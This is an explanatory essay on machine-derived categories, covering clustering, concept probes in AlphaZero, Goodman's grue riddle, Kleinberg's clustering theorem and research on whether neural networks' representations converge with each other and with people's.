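# Machine-derived categories and human knowledge: whether people can learn, check and rely on concepts that machines form

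## What is a machine-derived category, and how does a machine form one?

A machine-derived category is a way of grouping things that a computer system forms from data, or from practice against itself, without a person defining it. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, produced 200 such categories from microscope slides of bowel cancer. Their software cut the slides into small square patches and grouped the ones that looked alike. One group contained small clumps of tumour cells beside fat, a combination that was not among the standard features doctors had recorded for these patients.

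Some machine-derived categories match a word people already have, but others match nothing in the textbooks. These unfamiliar categories give practical importance to an old philosophical worry about whether people can learn such a category, how they would check it, and when it makes sense to rely on it without learning or checking it.

### Category and concept

A category is a way of grouping things, so that some count as members and others do not. Almost any collection of things can be a category. Noba's *Categories and Concepts*, a psychology textbook chapter, gives the example of the things on its author's desk: some dust, papers, a monitor, two pens, a cup and an orange. This is a poor category because membership tells you only where a thing is. Trucks are a better category because knowing that something is a truck lets you guess a good deal about it.

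A person or system has a concept when it can apply a category and use it in inference or action. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lists three main answers: representations in the mind, abstract objects such as the meanings of words, and abilities. On the ability view, having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and draw some conclusions about them. This view suits machines best because researchers can test a machine's abilities without first settling whether it has a mind.

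Being able to sort things into a category is not enough to have a concept of it. English speakers can hear "r" and "l" as different sounds without any idea of "r" that they could reason with (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, likewise requires both competence in judging what falls under the concept and the ability to do something with it. Some philosophers doubt that machines meet this standard. Boge, whom Freiesleben discusses, holds that neural networks develop only "functional concept proxies", which can stand in for a concept in certain contexts but don't capture its meaning. This dispute is about what to call the machine's ability, and the categories exist whichever name is used.

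### Clustering, by hand

Much medical software sorts tissue into types that people named beforehand. The review *Recent advances of pathomics in colorectal cancer diagnosis and prognosis* describes one system that uses nine types, including fat, mucus and smooth muscle. A clustering program instead takes unlabeled items and groups similar ones together, without predefined types.

The most common method, k-means, is simple enough to do on paper. For example, imagine six tissue patches, each with a score for fat and a score for fibrous tissue.

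| Patch | Fat | Fibre |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 6 |
| D | 9 | 0 |
| E | 6 | 6 |
| F | 9 | 6 |

A person first chooses how many groups to look for, for example two. EPFL's *k-means*, a university course page, describes the procedure. The algorithm places one centre for each group, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

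If the starting centres are on A and B, the first groups are {A, C} and {B, D, E, F}, because C is nearer to A, while D, E and F are nearer to B. The centres then move to the groups' averages, (0, 3) and (6.75, 3). B is now nearer to the other group's centre, at a squared distance of 3² + 3² = 18, than to its own, at 3.75² + 3² ≈ 23.1. B switches groups, the centres move to (1, 2) and (8, 4), and after that no patch changes group. The program has separated low-fat patches from high-fat ones without being asked to sort by fat.

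Each round lowers, or at least does not raise, the total squared distance from the points to their centres:

W = Σⱼ Σ_{i in group j} ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖²

Here xᵢ is a point and μⱼ is the centre of its group. Dividing the patches by fat gives W = 60. But the procedure can get stuck. If the centres start on B and E instead, A and D join B, while C and F join E. The centres then move to (4, 0) and (5, 6), and the procedure stops. It has now divided the same patches by fibre, with W = 84, only because the centres started in different places.

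Which division comes out better depends on the scale used to score each property. The fat division has the lower W, 60 against 84, but if fibre is scored on a scale twice as fine, so that every 6 becomes a 12, W for the fat division rises to 204 while W for the fibre division stays at 84. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, makes the general point that how similar two things are depends on which properties one compares and how much weight each gets.

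Wulczyn and colleagues ran k-means on 100,000 patches from tissue slides. Each patch was represented by a list of numbers from a neural network that had learned visual similarity from ordinary photographs, not from tissue. The researchers tried eight values for the number of groups, from 10 to 500. They kept 200 because the best ten groups at that setting explained the most about the risk scores from a second network, which they had trained on the slides to predict survival. The researchers thus chose the measure of similarity and the number of groups, and k-means sorted the patches into those groups.

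### Categories formed on the way to something else

A neural network is made of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes on the result. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the errors in the network's predictions.

People usually supply the answers that a network has to predict, but not the features it uses to predict them. Freiesleben cites a network that learned to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Its designers wanted two categories, husky and wolf, and the network formed a third, snow, to separate them. People already have a concept of snow. However, Freiesleben also points to research by Ilyas and colleagues in which networks relied on texture patterns that predict what is in a picture but that people do not use. "Machine-derived" therefore describes where a category came from,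 whether or not anyone has a word for it.

In self-play, people do not even supply the answers. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was trained. The network starts with random weights. Given a position, it outputs a probability for each move and an expected result. A search procedure then tries out continuations and arrives at better probabilities. Training adjusts the network to match the search's probabilities and the actual results of the games more closely. Every 1,000 training steps, an updated network replaces the one generating the games, and the experiment ran for a million steps. The rules define a win but not which positions call for attack or patience, so the network has to form any category of that kind from the games it plays.

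### Looking for a category inside a network

A neural network turns each input into a series of lists of numbers, called internal representations, before producing an output. Researchers look for concepts in these representations and usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these representations.

Suppose a network turned every chess position into two numbers. Two positions in which the player to move has both bishops become (3, 1) and (6, 4), and two in which the player doesn't become (1, 3) and (4, 6). Neither number separates the cases by itself. The first, for example, is 3 or 6 with both bishops and 1 or 4 without. But the first number minus the second is 2 for both positions with the bishops and −2 for both positions without. A linear probe is a formula of this type. It multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds the results. Researchers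 fit the weights to labelled examples. Here the weights are 1 and −1, and the direction (1, −1) is the concept vector for "has both bishops". A new position at (7, 6) scores 1, which the standard logistic function converts to a probability of about 73% that the player has both bishops.

The bishop pair is a simple example from McGrath and colleagues. Their probes worked the same way on longer lists, with up to 100,000 positions for fitting and another 30,000 for testing. They also ran the probes on a network with random weights. Without that comparison, a good score might reflect something easy to read off the board rather than anything the network had learned.

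A successful probe shows that a simple formula can pick up the information in a network, but not that the network uses it. For Freiesleben, part of a network represents a concept only if it responds when the concept applies and tampering with it disturbs the concept's role in the prediction. The computer scientist Been Kim and colleagues developed a method that goes some way towards testing this. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) describes how researchers collect pictures of striped things, find the matching vector, and then measure whether the network's classification of "zebra" is sensitive to it.

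All of this requires someone to bring the concept along. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, wanted concepts that nobody could have brought. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search rated best with lines that it rated lower, and looked for a vector v that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the internal representations of positions on the better and the worse line. Among the vectors that qualify, they take the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most weights at zero. If the better line gives (4, 3) and the worse one (2, 2), and we ask for a gap of at least 1, then the vector (0.5, 0) does the job at a cost of 0.5, while (0, 1) costs twice as much. (The example needs the gap because a vector of zeros satisfies the bare inequality.)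 What comes out is a direction with no name attached.

These methods all search for straight lines, so they may miss a concept that a network encodes along a curve, as Schut and colleagues concede. An earlier version of their study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), cites evidence that different sets of labelled examples for the same concept can lead to inconsistent conclusions. Newer tools such as sparse autoencoders don't need labelled examples, but they still look for directions, splitting a representation into many at once.

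### Shared, human-only and machine-only concepts

In a 2022 keynote, Kim pictured human and machine representations as two overlapping regions. Schut and colleagues write H for what humans have and M for what machines have, so M ∩ H is what both have, H − M is what only humans have, and M − H is what only machines have. A chess player's sense that the opponent is short of time belongs to H − M, because AlphaZero's input contains nothing about the clock.

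The usual example of M − H is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, a Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished the commentators, and AlphaGo won the game. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim says that people may be able to understand the move in retrospect, with pages of detail, but do not quite understand it. This caution seems right, because a single move is an output, not a concept. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) says only that AlphaGo "may have had" a general concept behind the move, and nobody has yet shown what that concept was.

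In the picture of two overlapping circles, "machine-only" describes the present state of things. Freiesleben counts a concept as human once at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so a machine-only concept can become human when someone learns it. An alien concept is a much stronger idea, since it matters to a machine's behaviour and people *cannot* come to understand it. The two circles don't establish that any such concepts exist. Even where the circles overlap, Hewitt and colleagues expect that close inspection would reveal differences between the human and machine concepts. They mention a single unit in a language network that tracks whether a text is positive or negative. Researchers called it the "sentiment neuron", a familiar name that makes it easy to forget that what the unit tracks probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

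### Outside observation, beyond control

The claim that machine-derived categories lie outside human observation and beyond human control conflates three conditions, each of which makes it difficult in a different way to judge whether a category is any good.

Some datasets are too large for people to examine in full. A pathologist can examine any one patch of tissue, but one of the two patient groups on which Wulczyn and colleagues tested their system yielded 2,568,691 patches. At one second each, viewing them all would take about 89 eight-hour days. Their pathologists marked known features on 161 slides, out of many thousands. When people can check only a sample of a category's members, they must infer the rest and may never see a rare kind of mistake. Other data, such as radio signals, present a different problem because people cannot perceive them at all without an instrument.

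A separate difficulty is that no human chose or labelled the category. When a network sorts tissue into nine named types, a pathologist can mark its answers right or wrong, but a cluster has no correct labels to check against. It consists of whatever lies nearest to its centre, and people describe it afterwards. Pathologists wrote descriptions for the ten groups that best accounted for the survival network's scores, and one of these begins "Out of focus regions". That group may reflect the microscope as much as the disease. Even perfect agreement on which patches belong to it would not show what the group represents.

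Retraining can also change a category without anyone deciding that it should. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights and looked at its reply to a well-known opening, the Ruy Lopez. Two of the networks gave a knight move 92.8% and 88.9% of their initial preference. The other two gave it 5.5% and 7.7% and strongly favoured a pawn move. A difference in preferred moves is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of categories would be, and many experts consider the two moves equally good, so perhaps nothing in chess favours either. Still, what someone had learned about one network's preference here would have been wrong for another trained the same way. A careful study of a category may therefore apply only to the version of the system that was studied.

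That does not always happen, and how often it does is an empirical question. When Wulczyn and colleagues recomputed their group centres from a different set of patients, they found the clumps of tumour beside fat again, with similar results. People still choose the data and the measure of similarity and decide when to retrain, but they do not choose the resulting category.

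## Do the data alone determine which categories are right?

Data rule out many categories but leave others that fit equally well, so the choice between them has to depend on something besides the data. The choices that people make before they run a program such as k-means therefore still matter, however much data they have. Philosophers made this point with an example about emeralds, and mathematicians have since proved versions of it for clustering programs and neural networks.

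### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made up the word "grue" to show the problem. An emerald is grue if someone examines it before a chosen future date, such as 1 January 2036, and finds it green, or if nobody examines it before that date and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far was green, and therefore also grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But if a miner first digs up an emerald in 2037, the first statement implies that it is green and the second that it is blue. Nobody believes the second statement, and the riddle is to explain what is wrong with it.

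Goodman answered the obvious objection that "grue" has a date in its definition by showing that the same objection can be made to "green", as Buckner (2020) recounts in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. "Bleen" is the reverse of grue, meaning blue if examined before 2036 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define green as "grue if examined before 2036, and bleen otherwise", so for them green would be the category with a date in its definition.

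The same thing can happen to a machine. Suppose a learning program predicts that the next item will have the label that all the earlier ones had. If its table of emeralds records each stone as green or blue, it predicts green. If the table records each stone as grue or bleen instead, it predicts grue, which means blue for a stone first examined in 2037. The program and the stones are the same in both cases, so the predictions differ only because of the coding.

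*Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) describes Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis, as learning theory's answer to Goodman. But Goodman replied that what counts as simple depends on the language, as Aaronson (2011) reports in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. "All emeralds are grue" is a short sentence for anyone whose language has "grue" as a basic word. A preference for simplicity therefore requires a starting vocabulary, which observations of emeralds don't provide.

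Grue is an artificial example, but *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) warns that ruling out this one word would not solve the riddle, which is about which scientific models deserve to be taken seriously. Real cases are easy to find. The network that used snow to separate huskies from wolves had formed a category that matched the animals' names in its training photographs. The match fails when a husky or a wolf is photographed against the background typical of the other.

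### A machine has no track record

Goodman's solution was that people have repeatedly used the category green, but not grue, to make predictions. Goodman (1984) calls the result entrenchment. In his view, a category is right because people have entrenched it, and its rightness does not explain why they did.

Goodman's rule, in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, puts a category that a machine has just formed at a disadvantage, but only when categories conflict. A new category loses when it makes a prediction that contradicts one from a better-established category. Where no established category makes a prediction, people are free to try the new one. The clumps of tumour cells beside fat in the bowel cancer study were in roughly this position.

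The harder case is when the old category and the machine's category give different forecasts for the same patient. Entrenchment favours the old one however good the machine's data are. This seems too conservative, because zoologists were right to stop grouping whales with fish, even though that category was very well entrenched. Goodman leaves some room for such changes, since he describes entrenchment as inertia modified by invention, but he doesn't say when a new category should replace an old one.

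The history a machine builds up in training can't rule out a category like grue, because training keeps categories that have worked so far, and grue has too. The categories AlphaZero kept through its training, for example, had presumably helped it to predict the results of games.

### Similarity and the ugly duckling

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in his 1969 essay *Natural Kinds* that people and other animals are born with a sense of which things resemble each other. Two green emeralds look alike to us, and a green one and a blue one do not, whatever the date. Natural selection explains why this sense is useful, since animals whose sense of similarity led them to bad predictions tended to leave fewer descendants.

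This is a decent explanation of why people prefer green to grue. It gives much less reason to trust our sense of similarity about tissue under a microscope, because judging such tissue played no part in our ancestors' survival. Quine accepted that science has to revise the innate groupings. A neural network gets its standard of similarity from its design and training, not from evolution. In the bowel cancer study, that standard came from ordinary photographs.

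Can a machine do without such a standard and just count what things have in common? The physicist Satosi Watanabe showed in the 1960s that it can't. Take four objects, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Each can be in or out of a group, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible groups, counting the empty one. Now count the groups that contain both *a* and *b*:

{*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *b*, *c*}, {*a*, *b*, *d*}, {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*}

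Given four objects, any two appear together in four of the possible groups, because each of the other two can be in or out. If membership in each group counts as a property, then all pairs are equally similar. Watanabe called this the ugly duckling theorem, since by this count the duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

*Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) notes that any two of *n* objects appear together in 2ⁿ⁻² of the possible groups. The six tissue patches in the k-means example can form 64 groups, and each pair appears together in 16 of them. By this count, patch A, which has no fat or fibre, is no more like B, which has a little fat, than like F, which has plenty of both.

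To break the tie, some groups have to count for more than others. If {*a*, *b*} counts double, then *a* and *b* score 5 and every other pair still scores 4. The theorem allows similarity to be real, but someone or something has to set the weights. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* proposes giving more weight to groups that a shorter computer program can generate. This is reasonable, but the length of a program depends on the programming language, so Goodman's point about simplicity applies here too. The choice of language matters less for long descriptions than for short ones, because a program that translates between two languages has a fixed length.

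### Does nature set the weights?

A realist about natural kinds thinks that the weights are not up to us. A natural kind is a grouping that reflects structure in the world and so supports reliable generalisation. Gold is the textbook example, because someone who learns the melting point of one pure sample knows it for the rest.

David Lewis gave the strongest version of this view in a 1983 paper, *New Work for a Theory of Universals*. Any collection of things, however random, corresponds to some property, but Lewis held that only a small minority of properties are perfectly natural. The shorter another property's definition in terms of these, the more natural it is. Green is more natural than grue because its definition is shorter. This answers Goodman's riddle without relying on human habits, but it doesn't tell anyone how to recognise the perfectly natural properties. Lewis expected physics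 to find them, and a definition of a tumour pattern in the terms of physics would be impractically long.

Richard Boyd's theory is easier to apply to machines. Boyd thought that many kinds, including biological species, are clusters of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Cats tend to have fur, whiskers and four legs because they share ancestors and breed with one another, and a cat that loses a leg is still a cat. According to *William Whewell, Cluster Theorist of Kinds* (2023), Whewell had a cluster theory more than a century before Boyd. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, loosens Boyd's theory and requires only that the cluster be stable, so that people can reliably infer the rest of the properties from some of them.

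Clustering programs group things that share properties, so on a cluster theory of natural kinds they have a fair chance of finding such kinds. Ward (2026), in *Natural Kinds and Machine Learning*, warns against treating the sorting done by a network trained on human labels as scientific classification, because the network may find some formula that separates two labelled groups even if the members of each group have little else in common. Ward uses a cluster theory to argue that male and female brains are not natural kinds, but allows that some methods without labels might help to find kinds if researchers apply them with caution.

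Even a stable cluster with a mechanism behind it may be the wrong category for a given purpose. The patches that pathologists described as out of focus probably belong together because of how a lens works. That category would be useful for repairing microscopes, but someone treating cancer would want to get rid of it. Brigandt, in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'*, argues that philosophers should study any kind together with the human aims it serves. Khalidi, in *Natural Kinds*, keeps the traditional term but takes scientific practice as the guide to which kinds there are. On either approach, measurements alone don't settle what the categories are for.

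### Kleinberg's theorem

Suppose people have already agreed on how to measure the distance between any two items. Even then, there is no ideal way to turn distances into groups. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg set out three conditions that a clustering method ought to meet:

- Scale-invariance: if every distance grows or shrinks by the same factor, the groups stay the same. Measuring in inches instead of centimetres should not matter.
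- Richness: for every possible way of dividing the items, there are some distances that would lead the method to that division.
- Consistency: if items in the same group move closer together and items in different groups move further apart, the groups stay the same.

Each condition sounds harmless, but no method meets all three. Three points are enough to show why. By richness, some distances, say 5, 6 and 7, must lead the method to keep all three points separate, and others, say 1, 2 and 2, must lead it to put them in one group. Multiplying the second set by 7 gives 7, 14 and 14, and by scale-invariance the points must still form one group. But moving the separate points further apart can also change 5, 6 and 7 to 7, 14 and 14, and by consistency those points must stay separate. The method can't do both. The same argument works for other distances and for any set of two or more points.

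A clustering method can meet any two of the conditions. Kleinberg showed this with single linkage, which starts with each point in its own group and repeatedly joins the two nearest groups. The condition it fails depends on the rule for when to stop joining.

| Stopping rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Stop at a chosen number of groups | Richness, because it never returns any other number |
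| Join only points within a fixed distance | Scale-invariance, because a change of units changes the groups |
| Join only points within a fixed fraction of the largest distance | Consistency, because pushing two groups apart raises the limit and can make other groups merge |

Margareta Ackerman and Shai Ben-David replied in 2008 that the conflict comes from imposing these conditions on a method. They applied similar conditions to measures of quality, which score a division that someone has already made, and found that the conditions no longer conflict. Consistency requires a method to return the same division as before, but it requires only that a measure not give that division a worse score. Another division's score may improve by more and overtake it. Vincent Cohen-Addad and colleagues avoided the conflict differently in 2018, by requiring consistency only while the best number of groups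 stays the same.

These replies resolve most of the theorem's paradox, but they don't establish a single right answer. Several different measures satisfy Ackerman and Ben-David's conditions, and these can disagree about which division is best. The theorem also takes the distances as given, so the choice of scale, which mattered so much in the k-means example, comes before Kleinberg's conditions apply.

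### The same pictures from different factors

Neural networks still face this problem, even though they learn their own measure of similarity. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that, contrary to many researchers' hopes, a network cannot work out the separate factors behind unlabelled pictures without built-in assumptions about the data or the model. Such factors include the size of an object and the brightness of the light.

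A special case shows why. Let size and brightness vary independently across the pictures, each following the same bell curve centred on zero. Now define two new factors:

*u* = (size + brightness) / √2 and *v* = (size − brightness) / √2

*u* and *v* also vary independently and follow the same bell curve. They contain the same information as size and brightness, since size, for example, is (*u* + *v*) / √2. A model that draws pictures from *u* and *v* can therefore produce exactly the same collection as one that draws them from size and brightness, and more pictures won't show which pair is the true one. Locatello and colleagues proved that infinitely many such mixtures exist whenever there are two or more independent factors.

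They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. Random starting points and training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no dependable way to pick out the good models without labels. The proof covers only learners that work from the pictures alone, without any labels or other outside help.

The philosopher Eli Hirsch raised a similar puzzle about language in *Dividing Reality* (1993). Imagine people who have no word for green. They say "gricular" for anything green or circular, and "grincular" for anything green or not circular. A thing is green exactly when it is both gricular and grincular, so these people can state every fact we can and make the same predictions. Hirsch asked why their way of dividing the world would be any worse than ours, and found difficulties with each answer he considered. Lewis could say that their words are less natural, but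 it is hard to see why that should matter to them.

In this case, at least, there is a practical reason to prefer size and brightness to *u* and *v*. If someone changes the lamp, brightness shifts and size doesn't, while *u* and *v* both shift. A person or machine that thinks in terms of size and brightness then has one thing to correct instead of two. This reason comes from seeing what happens when something changes, which a fixed set of pictures doesn't show.

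### Where the assumptions get in

In 2008 Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, argued in his essay *The End of Theory* that with enough data, scientists could find patterns without starting from hypotheses. The philosopher Mel Andrews calls this hope the theory-free ideal and argues that machine learning doesn't fulfil it. The mathematical results support Andrews, because collecting more data doesn't close the gap they describe.

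Some of the assumptions come from a system's architecture, the way its designers connect its parts. Many image networks apply the same small filters all over a picture, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The training objective adds more assumptions. The bowel cancer researchers chose their number of groups with survival in mind, and might well have chosen a different number if they had wanted to predict something else. AlphaZero came about as close as any system has to learning without human examples, but its designers still gave it a network design, a search procedure and a definition of winning.

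Dubova and Goldstone (2023) argue in *Carving joints into nature* that scientists' existing concepts shape the evidence they later use to judge those concepts. For example, researchers test treatments for schizophrenia on people with that diagnosis. Scientists also measure the features that distinguish their categories more accurately than they measure other features, and they seldom look for differences within a category. A program that clusters the resulting records may then reproduce the old categories because they were already built into the data. According to Dubova and Goldstone, even the periodic table had hundreds of rivals, and earth scientists have one that arranges the elements by their geological behaviour.

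So every machine-derived category depends on assumptions from at least these sources, and none is a neutral description of the world. Mollema (2024), in *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds*, describes a debate about how much credit that leaves for the machine. David Watson had claimed that we learn to identify natural kinds through clustering algorithms "or something very much like them". Tom Sterkenburg objected that the important work is done earlier, when someone chooses the distance measure, and that clustering has no clear standard of success. Watson (2023), in *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg's Commentary*, answered that such choices are part of the algorithm, and that clusters can be tested for stability and generalisation.

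Mollema thinks both go too far. Clustering can be useful to science without being mathematically ideal, but the kinds it finds may not be natural kinds. For example, people call many liquids "water" even though they contain much besides H₂O. Sterkenburg seems right that a clustering program can't validate its own results. Watson's last point matters more in practice, because it gives people something to check.

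### Some assumptions work better than others

A category that depends on assumptions can still be a good one if those assumptions fit the world well. Aaronson says of the grue riddle that if we define our basic concepts "against the grain of the world", we shouldn't be surprised when our descriptions get clumsy and our predictions fail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a similar case for neural networks. The world has regularities, such as the swing of a pendulum, that allow a short formula to replace a long list of observations. Training data reflect these regularities, and a network does well on new cases to the extent that it has learned them.

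The best evidence for this comes from networks trained on pictures with random labels. A large network can memorise these pictures, but it then does no better than chance on new ones. The same network does well on new pictures if it is trained with the correct labels. Its architecture and objective are the same in both cases, so its assumptions alone can't explain the success, and there must be something in the correct labels for it to learn.

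This reply works best where rival categories make different predictions that someone can test. We can photograph a husky on grass to see whether a category depends on the animal or the background, but we can't yet check an emerald from 2037. More pictures from the same collection won't help if the background matches the animal in all of them, which is one reason medical researchers test their clusters on patients from elsewhere.

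Better generalisation also doesn't guarantee categories that people would recognise. Buckner applies Goodman's riddle to the features behind adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that people don't notice, but enough to make a network misclassify them. Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures in this way, labelled each one with the fooled network's answer, and trained a new network on them. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. The new network still did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, so the features it had learned were real patterns in the data, even though people can't see them. Nobody has ever used these features to predict anything, so they have almost no standing by Goodman's criterion, though their generalisation gives them some, at least for pictures from similar sources. Experiments can test whether other networks, or people,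 would settle on the same features.

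## Do machines and people arrive at the same categories?

Machines and people arrive at only some of the same categories. Networks trained separately by different teams tend to group familiar things in similar broad ways, and people use many of the same groups. The groupings match less closely in the finer detail, and they stop matching on inputs designed to expose information a network doesn't use. How much the similarity matters also depends on its cause, because networks may resemble each other because they found the same structure in the world or simply because they learned from the same data.

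### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that as neural networks grow and train on more varied data and tasks, their internal representations approach a single statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. Pictures and text correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that a network can infer the underlying reality from either.

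Three things could explain this convergence. Fewer representations can handle a thousand tasks than can handle ten, so training on more tasks leaves fewer ways for networks to differ. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best solution, if there is one, and training favours simple solutions. Goodman's point about simplicity applies to this last reason, because the same solutions may be simple for networks of similar design. Those networks would then converge because of their design.

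Huh and colleagues also show mathematically that convergence would occur in an idealised world. Some networks learn by predicting which things occur together. For these, the similarity of two things *a* and *b* settles, up to a constant, at

K(*a*, *b*) = log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ]

Suppose dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leads in 5%, and both in 4%. If they appeared independently, both would be in 0.5% of scenes, so the ratio inside the brackets is 8. If every scene has one photo and one caption, and neither leaves anything out, the ratio is 8 in both the photos and the captions. A network that learns from the photos and another that learns from the captions would then arrive at the same similarities.

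Real captions leave out much of what a picture shows, and a photograph can't show an abstract idea such as a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't cover such cases, but they have one encouraging example from real data. They estimated how similar colours are from how often they appear near each other in pictures, and made a separate estimate using language models. Both estimates roughly matched how people perceive colours.

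### Counting shared neighbours

Nobody can compare two networks' lists of numbers directly, because the lists may differ in length and the same position can mean different things in each. Researchers often compare neighbours instead. They give both networks the same collection of items, find each item's *k* nearest neighbours in each network, and calculate

score = (number of neighbours in common) / *k*

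They then average this over all the items. For example, with *k* = 2, if the items nearest a captioned photo of a husky are a wolf and a malamute in an image network, and a malamute and a sledge in a language model, that item's score is 0.5. With 1,024 items and *k* = 10, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike. They also compared image networks with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those in the image networks. But the score for this match reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

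### Fairer baselines and larger collections

Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that measures comparing the overall arrangement of items, rather than counting neighbours, give higher scores to networks that use more numbers to represent each item. This happens even when the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every pair of layers across two networks and report the best match. Two 30-layer networks give 900 chances of a lucky match, compared with 100 for two 10-layer networks.

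To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, recompute the score many times, and find a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A raw score *s* above the threshold becomes (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), and any score below it becomes zero. For example, if the raw score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.25, the corrected score is 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.2.

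They applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language networks. It reduced the correlation between one common measure of overall arrangement and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more able, the paired networks became more alike in which items they placed near each other, but not in how far apart they placed them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that this contrast is hard to interpret because the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

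*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious doubt about the neighbour result. In a collection of 1,024 items, a picture's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, and some may have little to do with it because the collection contains nothing closer. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score for an image network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a photo of a car, for example, the nearest item in a small collection may be the only other car, whichever network is used. In a huge collection, the image network's nearest item might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make.

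A harder test probably doesn't fully explain the lower score, because pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. The score for pictures and text also held steady when *k* grew with the collection so that it always covered the nearest 1%. Image and language networks therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the members of each one differently. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the text can't be the whole explanation. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that, on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the newer ones no longer followed the upward trend that Huh and colleagues had reported.

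Networks may be similar before they have learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), and attributes much of the similarity to shared design. Gröger and colleagues found that this type of measure gives inflated scores, so the figures need some caution. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) used a different measure and found almost no similarity between untrained networks.

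### Molecules and materials

Scientific models are a better test in one respect, because physics determines whether their predictions are right. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of which had learned about molecules, materials or proteins. Some receive a molecule as a string of letters showing how its atoms are connected, and others receive the atoms' positions in space. The two kinds still represented small molecules similarly, and the best matches were closer than any that Huh and colleagues had found between pictures and text. Models that predicted a material's energy more accurately also resembled the best model more closely.

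Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality, but their other results complicate this. On materials like those in training, models with the same training data were more alike than models with the same design. On larger and unfamiliar molecules, almost all the models did badly yet represented nearly the same information, because they missed the same important features. One model did well on small molecules without resembling the other good ones, although one of those beat it on a broader test.

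### Asking people the same questions

Two networks can represent pictures in similar ways and still differ from people. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) compared networks with people by showing people three pictures at a time and asking which was the odd one out. For a network, the odd one out is the picture left over after pairing the two it represents most similarly. Random guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time.

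Muttenthaler and colleagues collected answers from 473 people and treated the majority's choice as correct. They measured how much people agreed by comparing each person's answer with the majority choice among the others.

| Pictures | Networks | People |
|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 62% |
| From within one category | 46–63% | 66% |
| On either side of a category boundary | 70–94% | 89% |

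The networks did best at category boundaries, which isn't surprising, since several had trained on category labels. They had more trouble with the larger groups that contain those categories. One network placed lizards close to plants and fruit of a similar texture or colour, while people grouped them with other animals. Koepke and colleagues found broad agreement between networks roughly at the level of "dog" or "car", which is compatible with this failure at the level of "animal".

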